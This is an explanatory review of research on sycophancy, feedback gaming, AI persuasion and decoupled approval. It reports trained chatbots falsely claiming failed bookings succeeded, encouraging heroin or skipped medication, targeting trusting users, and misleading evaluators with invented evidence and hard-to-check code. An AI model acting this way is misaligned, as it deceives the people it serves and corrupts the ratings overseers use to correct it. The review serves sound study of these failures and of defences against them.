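An AI classifier flagged conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common severe type, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The mechanism was usually sycophantic validation and rarely outright fabrication. In most conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, the problem escalated as users sought confirmation, received it and built on it.

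In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. This shows that approval and risk can occur together outside the laboratory, but not that the distortion caused the approval, because people who come looking for confirmation may be easier to please, and few users rate anything. The share of these conversations in the set also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that the kind of people who give feedback may have changed.

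They also found about 50 cases in which users appeared to adopt false beliefs that Claude had validated and then acted on them, for example by ending a relationship. Most of these users continued to express the beliefs and did not express regret. In about 50 other cases, users sent personal messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, and often regretted it immediately. Users whose messages go badly have a reason to withdraw their approval, but users whose conspiracy theories Claude has validated may never find a reason to change their positive ratings.

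### Sycophancy in recent models

Published measurements vary widely, partly because studies test different things. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum, each by someone the forum's users had judged to be in the wrong. In tests between March and August 2025, the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time on average.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on messages written to provoke sycophancy. When the models had no information about the user, their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 per cent for the best model to 47.88 per cent for the worst, with some Claude models close to zero. Across all 14 models, inappropriate agreement averaged 34 per cent when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14 per cent when the user seemed open to it.

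Adding a short profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference. A company that tests a chatbot without its memory of users could therefore underestimate how sycophantic it will be in use.

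The near-zero scores suggest that developers can remove most sycophancy of this kind while still training on human feedback. But the test used invented users and scored only one response to each message, so it would miss flattery that builds up over a conversation. By October 2026, developers had also released newer models, which may score differently.

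## Experiments in which models win approval by misleading the rater

Agreeing with users is a fairly mild way to earn undeserved approval. Two research teams trained language models on approval and looked for worse behavior, such as false reports of success, harmful advice and invented evidence. One team used simulated users, and the other tested its models on people. Both found that training made the models better at winning undeserved approval, although later work has cast doubt on part of the second team's result.

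### Training a chatbot on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small 2024 chatbot that had already had safety training. They put it in four kinds of conversation:

- Therapy talk: a user wants to give in to a harmful urge, such as gambling, theft or violence, and asks what the chatbot thinks.
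- Booking help: a user asks for a flight, hotel, restaurant table or event ticket. The booking tool returns an error, which the chatbot can see and the user can't.
- Advice on an action: a user can't decide whether to do something harmful, such as skipping medication. After the chatbot replies, the user decides and reports back.
- Political questions: a user asks for the chatbot's opinion in words that give away their own.

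Another AI model wrote about 130,000 opening situations. A language model then played the users and rated each of the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10, as those users would.

In each round of training, the chatbot talked to a batch of simulated users. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples, and discarded the rest. They then adjusted the chatbot to make replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second less likely, and started the next round with new users. The process resembles repeatedly retraining a company's chatbot on ratings of its latest version. The researchers did not instruct the chatbot to manipulate anyone. It could find new behaviour only through random variation in its replies.

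### What earned good ratings

At first the researchers made every user "gameable", meaning the user would reward a harmful reply. Harmful replies became common within a few cycles and then grew more extreme.

In a therapy conversation, a chef who had overdosed and then promised his wife he would stay clean asked about taking heroin before a food critic's visit. The trained chatbot called it a great idea. On political questions, it came to endorse even the most extreme views.

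In the booking conversations, the tool failed every time, but the chatbot often claimed to have made the booking. Sometimes it carried on as if the tool had not failed, or suggested that the trip was a bad idea. The average rating rose from 2.9 to 8.3 out of 10.

The advice conversations came closest to changing the rater. A simulated transplant patient asked whether he could skip a dose of the drug that stops his body from rejecting the organ, and the chatbot encouraged him to take a break. He skipped it, reported feeling free, and was in a good mood when he rated the chatbot's next reply. The researchers had written the simulation so that harmful actions felt good at first. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead.

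None of this required a lasting change in what users wanted. Williams and colleagues call it "feedback gaming" and avoid the older term "feedback tampering" because it suggests a deeper change in the user.

They also had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied. Some of this reasoning looked like deliberate manipulation. In one example from Carroll's talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, the chatbot wrote a plan to stress the benefits of methamphetamine to an addicted user and leave out the harms. More often, its reasoning described the harmful advice as good for the user. A developer who searched the reasoning for signs of bad intent could therefore miss much of the harm.

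### When only 2 per cent of users are gameable

Most people who ask for help with an addiction probably don't want encouragement to continue, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with mixed populations of users. As few as 2 per cent were gameable, and the rest gave high ratings for compassionate, honest advice.

The chatbot still learned to encourage harm, but only with the gameable users. It could recognize them because each conversation began with a short profile of the user, like the memory some commercial chatbots keep. Gameable users had traits such as trusting the chatbot completely, while the others were independent.

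In one demonstration, the researchers wrote two profiles of a restaurant owner named Mateo that differed only in his character traits, with one describing him as independent and the other as trusting. Both versions sent the chatbot the same message, asking for help with his anger. The chatbot offered to help the independent Mateo find the causes of his stress, but told the trusting Mateo to yell at his staff more often.

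The next table shows the average ratings from each group of users. The last column gives the average for a population with 2 per cent gameable users.

| Chatbot | Gameable users | Other users | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 | 6.74 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 6.50 | 7.14 | 7.13 |
| Trained with only gameable users | 8.61 | 1.42 | 1.56 |

A chatbot that encouraged everyone's worst urges would get terrible ratings from the other 98 per cent, and its developer would notice at once. The targeted chatbot looks like an improvement because its overall average rating rises by about 0.4 points, with nearly all of the gain coming from users it treats well. Breaking the ratings down by group wouldn't expose the problem, because the gameable users are also more satisfied, so the developer would have to read their conversations to find it.

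Deleting the profiles might not stop the chatbot from targeting gameable users. In follow-up experiments, half of the users were gameable, and the researchers varied the clues that identified them. The chatbot learned to target users whose profiles said they liked red instead of blue, and did so faster than when the profiles described them as gullible. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made it more careful. It also learned to target gameable users without profiles when their messages differed from those of other users. When the opening messages differed only subtly or not at all, it could use a user's second message as a clue, but it made more mistakes. In those cases, about 75 per cent of its conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20 per cent of those with other users.

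### Attempts to prevent it

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into every training cycle. They used HH-RLHF (the dataset in which raters mildly favoured agreement) and a second safety dataset. This had little effect, even when the safety data made up 75 per cent of the training examples.

The researchers then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, look for harmful conversations and remove them before training. They tried giving it a simple instruction, a list of principles, or a five-point scale of harm, and they also tried using the rejected conversations as thumbs-down examples. These filters often reduced the harm, but none worked well in every setting.

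They failed in two ways. In therapy talk and political questions, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully, apparently by extrapolating from the borderline conversations that remained. In the other two settings, much of the harm was too subtle for the filter to catch.

In the booking conversations, a filter partly succeeded. The researchers told it that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding errors was deceptive. The chatbot stopped falsely claiming to have made bookings, but it learned to discourage people from booking at all. When one user wanted a film festival pass but was unsure about reading subtitles, the chatbot agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested starting with a trailer. Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole, since the incentive remains after each fix and may favour behaviour that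 is harder to detect.

The new behaviour is also harder for the user to detect. Someone falsely told that a restaurant is booked will find out on arrival, so a rating collected afterwards would probably reflect the lie, but a user who decides against the festival may never learn that the booking tool had failed.

### Standard tests that missed the change

The researchers also ran three public tests on the trained chatbots. Two came from Sharma and colleagues' 2023 work on sycophancy. One measures how much a user's stated opinion changes the chatbot's answers to quiz questions, and the other measures how much it changes the chatbot's feedback on a piece of work. The third measures how often the chatbot completes a sentence in a toxic way. Higher scores are worse on all three tests.

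| Chatbot | Quiz answers | Feedback on work | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking help | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice on an action | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

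The tests detected some deterioration when all users were gameable in therapy conversations or political questions, but none in the chatbot that targeted 2 per cent of users or in those that had learned to lie about bookings and give dangerous advice. The chatbot trained with added safety data scored better than the original, although it still encouraged harm in therapy conversations.

The harmful behaviour spread beyond the exact conversations used in training. The chatbot trained only on advice also lied about bookings, and its average rating on booking conversations rose from 2.9 to 7.7. The tests probably missed the behaviour because their questions lacked whatever had triggered it in training. A developer could catch it by testing the chatbot on conversations like those in its training data, but an outside tester usually won't have that data.

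### How much the simulation shows

The researchers designed these settings to make gaming possible. The booking tool never worked, so an honest chatbot could only disappoint people. Harmful actions always led to a good experience in the short term. The researchers instructed the model playing the gameable users to reward validation. The experiment therefore shows what training on such ratings can do, but not how often real people give them.

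The main results came from a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), which is small by commercial standards. The researchers saw similar increases in harm with three of Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. They also tried training over longer conversations, of up to ten turns, but the training was too unstable to show whether this makes manipulation worse.

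Williams and colleagues argue that their results matter even if only a few real users are gameable. Whether they do depends on how well a chatbot can identify those users. The profiles identified them reliably in the simulation, but a mistake lowers the rating a lot. Using the ratings in the first table, encouraging harm raises the expected rating only if the chatbot is at least 55 per cent sure that a user is gameable. If 2 per cent of users are gameable, a clue would have to be about 60 times as common among them as among everyone else to justify that much confidence. In real life, a liking for red is unlikely to be such a clue, though months of intimate conversation might provide one.

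### Testing people before and after RLHF

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied raters whose only job was to say whether an answer was correct. The raters had no stake in the answer, and the model had no information about them.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes to judge whether the chosen answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which most people would need around 15 minutes to read. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own test cases. They earned more for correct judgements, and weren't told whether an answer came from the model before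 or after RLHF.

The researchers trained one reading model on a reward model built from human judgements of similar arguments, and another on a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human ratings of programs to build a reward model for the programming task. A pilot study had found that people usually check a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests for the problem.

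RLHF barely changed how often the models were correct, but people approved of their answers more often.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Mistaken judgements | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

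The last column covers only questions that the models got wrong both before and after training. Acceptance of wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points in both reading experiments and by 18 in programming. In the first reading experiment, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

This happened even though the evaluators were still trying. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after RLHF. But the model's methods had changed. In the reading task, it invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting itself. Its faulty programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One of them passed only 27 per cent of the full set of tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58 per cent but failed the first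 test its evaluator tried.

As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true answers and the full set of tests. Correctness improved, and acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the effect, and that RLHF doesn't automatically make models misleading.

### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this experiment and found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* Micah Carroll also co-led the study with simulated users. The critics accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but argue that this experiment is poor evidence of how strongly ordinary RLHF does so.

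During training, the code cut each reading passage to fewer than 500 tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88 per cent of the questions could not be answered from what was left. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, without the passage. The model therefore usually lacked the text it needed to work out the right answer, and the reward model had no text to check the answer against. When the critics reran the original training, the model chose the same letter about 98 per cent of the time, whatever the question.

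Chandna and colleagues then retrained a model on the Chatbot Arena reward, giving both it and the reward model the full passages. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas the original experiment had found no improvement.

This is strong evidence that the original reading experiment was unrepresentative, but it doesn't settle whether RLHF makes answers more misleading. The critics tested only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study. A model that is right 72 per cent of the time could still be very convincing when it is wrong. The critics also ran the new model with the shortened passages, and report that "reward hacking" had already disappeared. But they define reward hacking as reward rising while accuracy falls, and the original result wouldn't meet that definition, because approval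 rose while accuracy stayed about the same.

The programming result has held up better. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. But *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, says its authors would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. The result still comes from only ten evaluators, nine of whom got worse, and it narrowly passed the usual test of statistical significance.

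The same post includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who say that popular training software commonly cuts off long texts, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. The second point is reasonable, since raters often judge work they can't fully check, but it doesn't justify also hiding most of the passage from the model that has to answer. A developer would normally fix the missing text, although a task too hard for the model could have a similar effect, because persuasion may then be easier to learn than the right answer.

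### Users' wishes and evaluators' time

The evaluators wanted to find the right answer but ran out of time or information, so longer deadlines, better tools or an expert's help might have protected them. A therapy-talk user who wants permission to gamble has already read the whole reply and likes it, so more time may make no difference. The booking user is more like the evaluators, because she would probably have given the false confirmation a low rating if she had seen the tool's error.

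Paid raters are also harder to target individually than users. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the particular person who will rate it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Replacing users' ratings with those of paid strangers would make it much harder for a company's chatbot to target the most trusting 2 per cent of users.

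## How far and for how long AI persuasion moves people

A model can persuade someone it knows nothing about, so taking ratings from strangers doesn't remove the risk of influence. But if persuasion is usually weak or soon wears off, the people who correct AI systems will be hard to influence. The best measurements come from experiments in which researchers told a chatbot to change people's minds about politics, conspiracy theories or charity.

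### What a four-point shift means

In most of these experiments, researchers ask people how much they agree with a statement, or favour a candidate, on a scale from 0 to 100. They ask again after the conversation and compare the answers with those of a control group that nobody tried to persuade. An average shift of four points might mean that everyone moved by four points, or that one person in ten moved by forty and the rest did not move.

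Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, ran experiments before elections in the US, Canada and Poland. In the US, 2,306 people talked to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* instead reports a shift of nearly four points among Harris voters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot.

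The number of people who changed sides fits Bailey and Torres's version better. According to a summary in Briefly's *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters*, one in 21 people switched to Harris after talking to her chatbot, and one in 35 switched to Trump after talking to his. A four-point shift therefore corresponded to about 5% of people changing their stated vote. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but was substantially bigger than that of campaign advertisements.

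Opinions moved further where they were probably less settled. In Canada and Poland, roughly one in ten people switched. In Massachusetts, a conversation about a ballot measure on psychedelics shifted support by more than ten points (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). Someone rating a chatbot's answer on an unfamiliar subject may be more like a voter thinking about the psychedelics measure than one thinking about Trump.

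### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. In them, 76,977 people in the UK discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for about nine minutes on average. The typical set-up moved people by 9.4 points, and those who started out opposed by 15.2.

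The researchers also varied the models and their instructions to see what increased the effect.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power used to train the model | 1.6 |
| Persuasion training, open models | 2.3 |
| Persuasion training, commercial models | 0.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
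| Information about the person | 0.4 |

For the persuasion training in the table, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one that the reward model scored highest. This resembles optimizing for human approval, except that the score predicts how much the person's opinion will change. The method made a model with 8 billion parameters about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, so a developer doesn't need the largest models to reach that level of persuasiveness.

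Information about the person helped surprisingly little, never adding more than one point even when the researchers trained the model to use it. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They found no clear benefit from interaction either, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message. Both results on tailoring suggest that using strangers as raters prevents a chatbot from singling out gullible users but doesn't make it much less persuasive.

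The most persuasive chatbots gave people the most information, and more of it was wrong. Fact-checking software, tested against professional fact-checkers, rated 81 per cent of all claims accurate. When researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Persuasion training lowered the accuracy of open models by about 2 percentage points.

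False claims don't seem to be why people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it said more false things but became no more persuasive. A chatbot that looks for as many supporting facts as possible may run out of true ones. Still, a developer who rewarded a chatbot for changing people's minds would unintentionally make it less accurate.

Requiring a chatbot to be accurate limits its persuasiveness more when it argues for something false. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary GPT-4o could increase people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that telling it to use only accurate information greatly reduced this ability. On a policy question, by contrast, a chatbot can often build a one-sided case from true facts.

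### AI against debate champions and canvassers

In a later experiment, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in the UK had a text conversation about a policy with either an AI or a skilled human persuader, without being told which. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

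| Persuader | Shift compared with control, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

A four-point shift is therefore slightly smaller than the one an ordinary person achieved by arguing over text, and roughly equal to the AI's lead over the debaters. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group.

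The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of about 37. Persuaders who made more checkable claims, whether human or AI, changed more minds.

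In another experiment, the AI competed against canvassers from a company that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. AI persuasion can therefore change what people do as well as what they say in surveys, although giving away part of a small bonus costs them little.

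### How much of the shift lasts

Researchers have followed up several of these experiments, with quite different results.

| Subject of the conversation | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| UK policies, with GPT-4o | 1 month | 36 to 42% |
| US presidential candidates | 1 month | About a third |
| A conspiracy theory the person believed | 2 months | No significant fading |
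| UK policies, with several newer models | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| Donations to Save the Children | About 4.5 months | No detectable effect |

The figure of 14 per cent comes from September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) contacted the people in their experiments again. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect had not faded faster than the humans'.

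Conspiracy beliefs are the exception. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it for about eight minutes. On a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. Follow-ups to the first experiment after ten days and two months found no significant return of the belief.

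In 2026, *Science* published an expression of concern about this paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* says that the researchers had screened participants inconsistently and that an error had added extra rows to the public dataset. In September, Costello and colleagues released corrected data covering 2,044 believers, and they still report a drop in belief of about 20 per cent that lasted two months. Brendan Nyhan, who worked on the Facebook experiment with like-minded sources, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The exact figures may change a little, but the finding looks sound.

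This effect may have lasted longer because the chatbot answered each person's own evidence, and someone who learns that a key piece of evidence is false has little reason to start believing it again. Political persuasion may also fade faster because people keep hearing arguments on both sides, which could gradually undo the effect of one conversation. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other. If the first is right, belief in a false claim about a specific fact might also last, unless the person later came across the truth.

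### Repeated contact

These experiments mostly measured the effect of a single conversation on each issue, but a chatbot's regular users talk to it again before the effect of the last one wears off.

Suppose a person talks to a chatbot once a month, each conversation moves her 4 points in the same direction, and 40 per cent of any shift survives until the next. After the first conversation she has moved 4 points. A month later 1.6 points remain, and the second conversation takes her to 5.6. The third takes her to 6.2 and the fourth to 6.5. If d is the shift from each conversation and s is the share that survives, the total approaches:

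d / (1 − s) = 4 / 0.6 ≈ 6.7

The influence levels off at 6.7 points, where she loses 4 points every month and the next conversation restores them. If she stops using the chatbot, the influence disappears within a few months.

This assumes the shift fades at a steady rate, but the evidence suggests it doesn't. If 40 per cent of the shift remained after each month, the 12.9 points that Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) measured would have shrunk to about 0.1 after five months and almost nothing after ten. The actual figure was 1.9. Most of the shift seems to fade quickly, while a small part lasts much longer.

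The result depends heavily on the part of each shift that lasts. Suppose that 14 per cent of each 4-point shift is permanent and the rest fades fast enough that 40 per cent of the shift remains after a month. Each conversation then adds about 0.6 points permanently. With monthly conversations, the person will have moved nearly 12 points after a year and more than 18 after two, and the total will keep rising. If the lasting part also fades, but over years, the total will settle somewhere above 6.7 points.

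This second calculation is rough because it combines fading rates from two different studies. The 1.9-point estimate is also imprecise. The lasting share could plausibly range from about 3 to 26 per cent, and nobody knows whether any of it is permanent.

Both calculations also assume that every conversation has the same effect. The effect will probably shrink as the person comes to agree, since people who start out opposed move furthest. It may also shrink because she gets bored, becomes suspicious or hears the other side. But she may instead come to trust the chatbot and move further each time. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) list repeated conversations as a question for future research.

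More frequent contact raises the limit. If 40 per cent of a shift survives a month of steady fading, about 97 per cent survives a day. At that rate, a chatbot that moved its user by a tenth of a point each day would eventually move her by 3.3 points. A single-conversation experiment would almost certainly miss an effect of a tenth of a point, so a chatbot that looks harmless in one could still influence its daily users.

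### From voters to evaluators

None of these experiments measured whether people rated an AI system differently after it had persuaded them. The chatbots also had instructions to persuade, unlike a chatbot that is only answering questions. The results therefore indicate what a system could do to its evaluators if training rewarded it for persuading them.

Warning evaluators probably won't protect them much. Nature Asia (2025) reports that participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. Costello and colleagues (2024) told people they were talking to an AI, and ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment in which debunking worked whether people thought their partner was an AI or a human. Distrust helps somewhat. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their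 minds more, but belief also fell among those with minimal trust in it.

Knowledge and pay might help more. A paid evaluator may lose a bonus or a job by believing a false claim, whereas a voter loses nothing by believing one about housing policy. But an evaluator who wants to be right still has to spot the errors. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), people's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate. People who heard inaccurate claims felt they had learned as much as those who heard accurate ones. The evaluators whom Wen and colleagues paid for correct judgements were also more easily misled after the model was trained with RLHF, although they checked as hard as before.

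Evaluators usually need time and tools as well as motivation. Nobody can check 37 claims in 14 minutes, but someone with an hour and a search engine could check most of 12 claims. Making the AI write both briefly and at human speed reduced its persuasiveness to the level of the best humans, and a developer could impose similar limits on anything evaluators have to judge. But shorter answers would leave out some useful information and can still mislead.

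The effect of persuasion also depends on how often an evaluator uses the system. A contractor who judges one answer is exposed only once, and most of the effect wears off, but testers who work with the same model every day are exposed repeatedly, as its regular users are, though they may be more sceptical.

### When someone argues back

In real life, people can often hear opposing arguments, and the 2026 study by Costello and colleagues provides some evidence that this helps. After a chatbot had increased people's belief in a conspiracy theory, a second, corrective conversation reversed the increase. A misled evaluator might therefore recover if another system explains what was wrong.

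The correction came last, so some of its effect might come from its position. AI has succeeded in both spreading and debunking conspiracy theories, which suggests that it can move people in either direction. To find out whether the truth has an advantage, researchers would also need to test whether a misleading conversation undoes an earlier accurate one.

AI debate is a proposal in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides which is right. Each system gets a reward for winning, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. For example, if one debater claims that a document supports its answer, the other can quote the sentence that contradicts it, and the judge then has to check one sentence instead of the whole document.

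If training only made both debaters better at producing impressive claims, their influence might cancel out without helping the judge. But if it also made them better at finding each other's mistakes, the judge would make better decisions even though both debaters had become more persuasive. The finding that people can't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones comes from conversations in which nobody pointed out the errors, so it is less worrying for debate.

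Debate works only if the judge can settle at least some disputes. An accusation of lying is itself a claim, and a judge who can't check either side may believe the more confident one. The debaters also need conflicting interests. If both gain from a judge who dislikes criticism of AI systems, neither has a reason to correct that bias. Ordinary users also seldom have a second chatbot arguing the other side when they press the thumbs-up button.

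### Small effects across millions of ratings

The limits on persuasion partly protect people's ability to correct AI systems. Most of a conversation's effect on political opinions fades within a year, so former and occasional users should remain fairly independent. They can also complain in public and change other people's minds. If one conversation shifts an evaluator's rating by a few points, a fault that lowers it by thirty should still be obvious.

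The fading of AI persuasion over time gives less protection to feedback that a company collects immediately. A user who presses the thumbs-up button at the end of a conversation does so when the conversation's influence on her is strongest, and her rating stays the same even if she changes her mind within a month.

Averaging doesn't remove this kind of influence either. Independent mistakes mostly cancel out, but a shift that everyone shares stays in the average however many people respond. Suppose version A of a chatbot deserves a rating one point higher than version B, but B persuades its users to rate it two points higher than they otherwise would, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. If 100 people rate each version, B will get the higher average rating about 64 per cent of the time. With a million people per version, B will practically always get the higher average,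 so the larger test makes the company more confident in the wrong choice.

The worse version can win only if it inflates its ratings more than the better version does, and by a margin larger than the difference in quality. If both inflate their ratings by two points, the better version will still win. A company that compares a good version with a terrible one is fairly safe, because the margin would have to be large.

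A small shift in ratings can therefore hide only a small loss of quality in any one comparison. Over many comparisons, the total loss can't exceed the total shift, as long as the company never accepts a lower rating. If ratings responded to influence as political opinions do, and the effect faded at a steady 40 per cent a month, monthly conversations that each shifted ratings by 4 points could hide a loss of up to 6.7 points.

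But the company's choices can raise that limit, because d in the formula grows each time the company picks a more persuasive version. At 13 points per conversation, about what the AI achieved against the debaters, the limit would be nearly 22 points.

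## Decoupled approval and counterfactual oracles

A persuasive chatbot trained on users' ratings of its replies gains from influencing those users. Several research groups have tried to design systems that score no higher for changing people's judgement. The systems can still influence people, but most of the designs don't depend on anyone noticing the influence.

### Rating an action the system did not take

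Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, imagine a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied she is and learns from her answers. It could raise her ratings by serving her well or by making her easier to satisfy. They want the assistant to follow her current preferences and gain nothing from changing them.

Their method, decoupled approval, collects feedback on a different action from the one the system carries out. In each situation s, the system draws an action a, which it carries out, and a query k, which is an action for a person to judge. It draws both from the same probabilities, but independently. The person's true rating of the query is δ(s, k), which should take long-term consequences into account. Meanwhile, the action leads to a new situation, s′, which may corrupt the rating on its way to the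 training algorithm. The algorithm therefore receives:

δ(s, k) + c(s′)

The corruption c(s′) depends on the action the system took, but not on the action it asked about. Suppose a robot can press a button that adds ten points to its next rating. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot gets feedback on the action it has just taken, so pressing the button earns ten extra points and becomes more likely. With decoupled approval, the ten points go to whichever action the robot happens to ask about. If it presses the button a tenth of the time, the average rating of every action it could ask about rises by one point, so their ranking stays the same.

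A supervisor could also rate each action before the system takes it, since an action can't corrupt a rating that already exists. But the system would have to wait for the supervisor at every step. With decoupling, the supervisor can give ratings later.

### Why the corruption cancels

After each rating, training adjusts the system's parameters, θ:

θ ← θ + α × (rating received) × ∇ log π(k | s)

Here π(k | s) is the probability that the system chooses k in situation s, and α scales the adjustment. The last term is the direction in which to change the parameters to make k more likely. The higher the rating, the larger the change in that direction.

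The proof that corruption has no effect on the average adjustment has three steps:

1. The rating received is a sum, so the average adjustment splits into a part that comes from the true rating and a part that comes from the corruption.
2. The system drew a and k independently, so the corruption that a causes is unrelated to k. The corruption part is therefore the average corruption multiplied by the average of ∇ log π(k | s).
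3. That second average is zero. Written out, it is the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities, which is always 1 and so never changes.

Only the part from the true rating remains. The corruption still adds noise to individual adjustments, but in the long run it doesn't bias them toward any action. If the query were always the action taken, the second step would fail.

### A rating stored in movable blocks

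Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1 point each, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. The simulation stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks on the floor, which the agent can push or throw. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

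| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
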